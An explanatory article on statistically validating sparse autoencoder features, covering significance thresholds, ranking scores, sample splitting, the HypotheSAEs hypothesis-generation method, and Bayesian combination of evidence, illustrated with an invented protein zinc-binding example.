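With enough data, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so it makes sense to require a minimum effect size as well. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) compared 16,384 features between two sets of disordered regions, stretches of protein without a fixed shape. A feature had to pass a false discovery rate of 0.001, have a log odds ratio above 1 and fire in at least 5% of the sequences of interest. The study also discarded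 features that peaked within two residues of a region's edge in at least half the cases, because they were probably artifacts of cutting the regions out of their proteins.

All these corrections deal only with chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), uncorrected tests link the activity of a language model with random weights to the sentiment of film reviews. A correction should remove those links, but it wouldn't remove a feature that detects one hospital's stain if that hospital supplied most of the tumour slides, because the feature's link with tumours would be real in the data and its p-value would be tiny.

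### How the ranking affects the choice

Researchers also have to decide how to rank features before they look at them. A ranking by how often features fire puts the ones that are always on at the top. One alternative is the ratio of how common an amino acid is where the feature fires to how common it is overall. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) points out that this kind of score mostly rewards features for firing rarely. Suppose, as an invented example, that a protein feature fires on 5 of a million residues, and one of them is the only selenocysteine (a rare amino acid) in the data. The ratio is (1/5)/(1/1,000,000) = 200,000. It would still be 200,000 if all five were selenocysteines and the data contained no others.

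The ranking should also suit the test that follows. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, ranked language model features by how closely their activity was associated with the model's output, then ablated them. In one example, removing the top feature hardly changed the probability that the model would answer "Turkish", while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing their overall results, which showed the same pattern. Among ablations that had any effect, a regression on the features' activity correctly predicted the direction of the effect in only 17–35% of cases. A prediction from the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in activity, was right in 91–97%. Choosing features for ablation by gradient also takes little compute, since it needs only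 one extra pass through the network per input.

### Choosing on one part of the data and testing on another

When researchers choose features by browsing, no formula can correct for the selection, because nobody knows how many patterns they would have found striking. They can avoid this problem by splitting the data. They explore one part, choose a few features, and test those on the other part. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of such methods, notes that the exploration can be entirely ad hoc. If the researchers choose 20 features, they can use a threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025 in the second part, which is 500 times less strict than the threshold for 10,000 features. The drawback is a smaller sample for the test.

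The data used to select features must be independent of the data used to test them. *Methods of Selective Inference for Linear Mixed Models* (2025) explains that clustered data have to be split by cluster. For proteins, this means keeping each family on one side of the split. The paper also warns that a different random split can lead to quite different selections. Researchers who try several splits and report the best one are again choosing after seeing the data.

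Researchers should write down the hypothesis before looking at the second part of the data. For a protein feature, they should specify the activation strength that counts as firing, the property the feature should predict, the controls, and the result that would count as failure. *Sample splitting for valid statistical inference in target trial emulations* (Stensrud, 2026) compares this to drug development, where pilot studies shape the protocol and a phase 3 trial then applies it to new patients.

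### HypotheSAEs

HypotheSAEs, the method Movva, Peng and colleagues present in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, combines these steps for texts that come with an outcome, such as headlines and their clicks. It trains a sparse autoencoder on embeddings, here lists of 1,536 numbers that each represent one text. A regression that sets most coefficients to zero then picks the 20 features that together best predict the outcome. For each feature, the language model GPT-4o compares ten texts on which the feature fires strongly with ten on which it fires weakly, and proposes three descriptions. The description that best separates 200 sample texts becomes the hypothesis, for example that headlines get more clicks if they mention being surprised.

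The test uses each feature's description rather than the feature itself. A second language model marks which held-out texts fit the description, and a regression tests whether those marks predict the outcome, at a significance threshold of 0.0025. Across headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress, 45 of 60 hypotheses passed, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for three other methods. If all 60 were false, we would expect an average of 0.15 to pass.

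A feature can predict the outcome while its description doesn't, but Movva and colleagues prove a limit on the gap. For an outcome between 0 and 1, let S be the difference in its average between texts with and without the feature, or with and without the described concept. Then

|S(description) − S(feature)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(concept absent), P(feature silent))

If precision and recall are both 0.9, and the concept and the feature are each absent from 95% of texts, the right-hand side is about 0.105. If the feature has S = 0.30, the value for its description is then at least 0.195.

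Some headlines appeared in several experiments, so to avoid leakage the researchers made sure that no headline was in both the training set (8,800 pairs) and the held-out set (4,400). But testing on held-out data from the same source can't expose a dataset artifact. For example, in a dataset of congressional speeches from 2005–2007, one of the strongest signs of a Republican speaker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", a procedural request. Republicans controlled both chambers in those years and so did much of the procedural work. The pattern would probably weaken or reverse in a Congress with a Democratic majority.

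Movva and colleagues also checked for novelty. In a larger run on the speeches, 33 of 100 hypotheses passed, and 28 still passed after the regression controlled for 300 partisan phrases from an earlier study. This shows that the hypotheses add information beyond the list of phrases, but they may not be new to political scientists. Another hypothesis that passed, that Democrats criticise tax breaks for the wealthy, is already well known.

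In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. To apply HypotheSAEs to proteins, researchers would need an outcome to predict, such as melting temperature. Proteins from heat-loving organisms tend to be stable, so a feature that only recognised those organisms would pass the test. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the selection step to account for variables that researchers name beforehand. If the organism's growth temperature were one of them, the method would select features that predict stability among organisms that live at similar temperatures.

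### What each explanation predicts

We expect different test results under each of the four explanations for an unmatched feature. The table gives the typical results, where "effect" means a larger effect than removing matched features has.

| Explanation | Second database | New seed | Second model | New data source | Ablation | Blinded review | Later release | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
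| Missing label | Match | Recurs | Recurs | Holds | Effect, if the network uses it | Clear rule | Existing term added | Confirms |
| Unrecognised regularity | No match | Recurs | Recurs | Holds | Effect, if the network uses it | Clear rule, if the display shows the pattern | At most a newly created term | Confirms |
| Dataset artifact | No match | Recurs | Recurs if training data overlap | Fails if the new source lacks the bias | Effect, if the network uses it | Clear rule | No lift over matched controls | Fails |
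| Dictionary artifact | No match, or a partial one | Often missing | Often missing | Varies | Often no clear effect | Vague rule, or one with odd gaps | Little or no lift | Inconsistent |

A new data source or an experiment can distinguish an unrecognised regularity from a dataset artifact, but ablation can't, because the network may use either. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that claims about the world need tests independent of the interpretability analysis and, where possible, of the model.

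Checking whether a feature recurs with a new seed or in a second model mainly helps identify dictionary artifacts, although absorption can persist across seeds. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, notes that recurrence alone doesn't validate a feature's meaning.

Experiments can't show whether a feature reflects a missing label or an unrecognised regularity, because both are real patterns. The only way to tell them apart is to check databases and publications and ask specialists.

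### Combining the results

Most of these results make an explanation more or less likely without ruling any out. By Bayes' rule, each result multiplies the odds, as a match in a second database did for a missing label. The multiplier, or *likelihood ratio*, is here P(result if regularity) / P(result if rival). Clinical geneticists use this rule to judge whether a gene variant causes disease. *Combining evidence for and against pathogenicity for variants in cancer susceptibility genes* explains that the grades of evidence in their guidelines fit powers of 2.08, with a ratio of about 4.3 for "moderate" evidence and about 19 for "strong" evidence. *OtoVCE*, a system for hearing-loss variants, starts from a probability of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. One strong and one moderate result would multiply those odds by 81, raising them to 9 to 1.

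Multiplying like this assumes that the results are independent once we fix which explanation is true. Suppose the odds of a regularity against a dataset artifact are 1 to 9, and the feature holds up in a new set of proteins. A regularity would always hold up and an artifact would do so one time in six, so the ratio is 6. If the feature also holds up in a second set, multiplying by 6 twice brings the odds to 4 to 1, an 80% probability of a regularity.

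But if both sets came from the same sequencing project, an artifact that survived the first would probably survive the second, say 90% of the time. The second ratio is then 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and the probability is only 43%. Computer predictions raise a similar problem in genetics, and the genetic guidelines cap the combined weight of such evidence.

The same reasoning applies to whatever made the researchers notice the feature. If they chose it because the examples that activated it most strongly looked alike, that resemblance belongs in the starting odds and can't count again as a test result.

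### From first sight to verdict

In the earlier invented example, researchers exploring half of the protein families noticed a feature that fires on a loop with two cysteines in uncharacterised bacterial proteins. They write down their hypothesis that the loop binds zinc and save a dated list of the proteins on which the feature fires. Saving the list takes little effort and will let them test the hypothesis against a later database release.

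Suppose that of 100 unmatched features that look this coherent, 60 have a missing label, 20 are dictionary artifacts, 18 are dataset artifacts and 2 mark unrecognised regularities. (This counts each feature once, under its main explanation.) The odds of a regularity are then 1 to 30 against a missing label, 1 to 9 against a dataset artifact and 1 to 10 against a dictionary artifact. The researchers start with the cheapest test. The three middle columns give invented likelihood ratios in favour of a regularity against each rival:

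| Result | Cost | Missing label | Dataset artifact | Dictionary artifact | Probability of a regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | | 2% |
| No match in other databases | An afternoon | 10 | 1 | 1 | 4% |
| Fires on the same loop in unrelated organisms | A day | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6% |
| Recurs with other seeds and dictionary sizes | Days | 1 | 1 | 5 | 13% |
| Ablation has a larger effect than for matched features | Days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 15% |
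| Blinded reviewers find a rule that works | Weeks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 17% |
| Specialists find no earlier description | Weeks | 12 | 1 | 1 | 31% |
| Active proteins bind zinc and silent ones don't | Months | 1 | 15 | 5 | 69% |

The ratios for ablation and review are low partly because a dictionary artifact that recurs across dictionaries is also more likely to pass those tests.

Researchers would drop 54 of the 100 features early because they match a known concept in another database. If a feature fired only in one group of bacteria, the researchers would suspect uneven sampling. If it disappeared in a larger dictionary, they would look for several narrower features that had replaced it. Between six and seven of the 100 features would reach the laboratory, including both real regularities. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that a real regularity passes every test.

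The specialists' search matters as much as the experiment. Without it, the same zinc result would put the probability of a regularity at 24% and of a missing label at 71%. The researchers would have good evidence that the loop binds zinc, but somebody would probably have described the loop already.

Given all the results in the table, the feature probably marks a zinc-binding loop that biologists have not yet described. There is a 17% chance that the specialists missed an earlier description, and about a 7% chance of each kind of artifact. A second laboratory could reduce the chance of an artifact by testing proteins from the half of the families that the researchers set aside.
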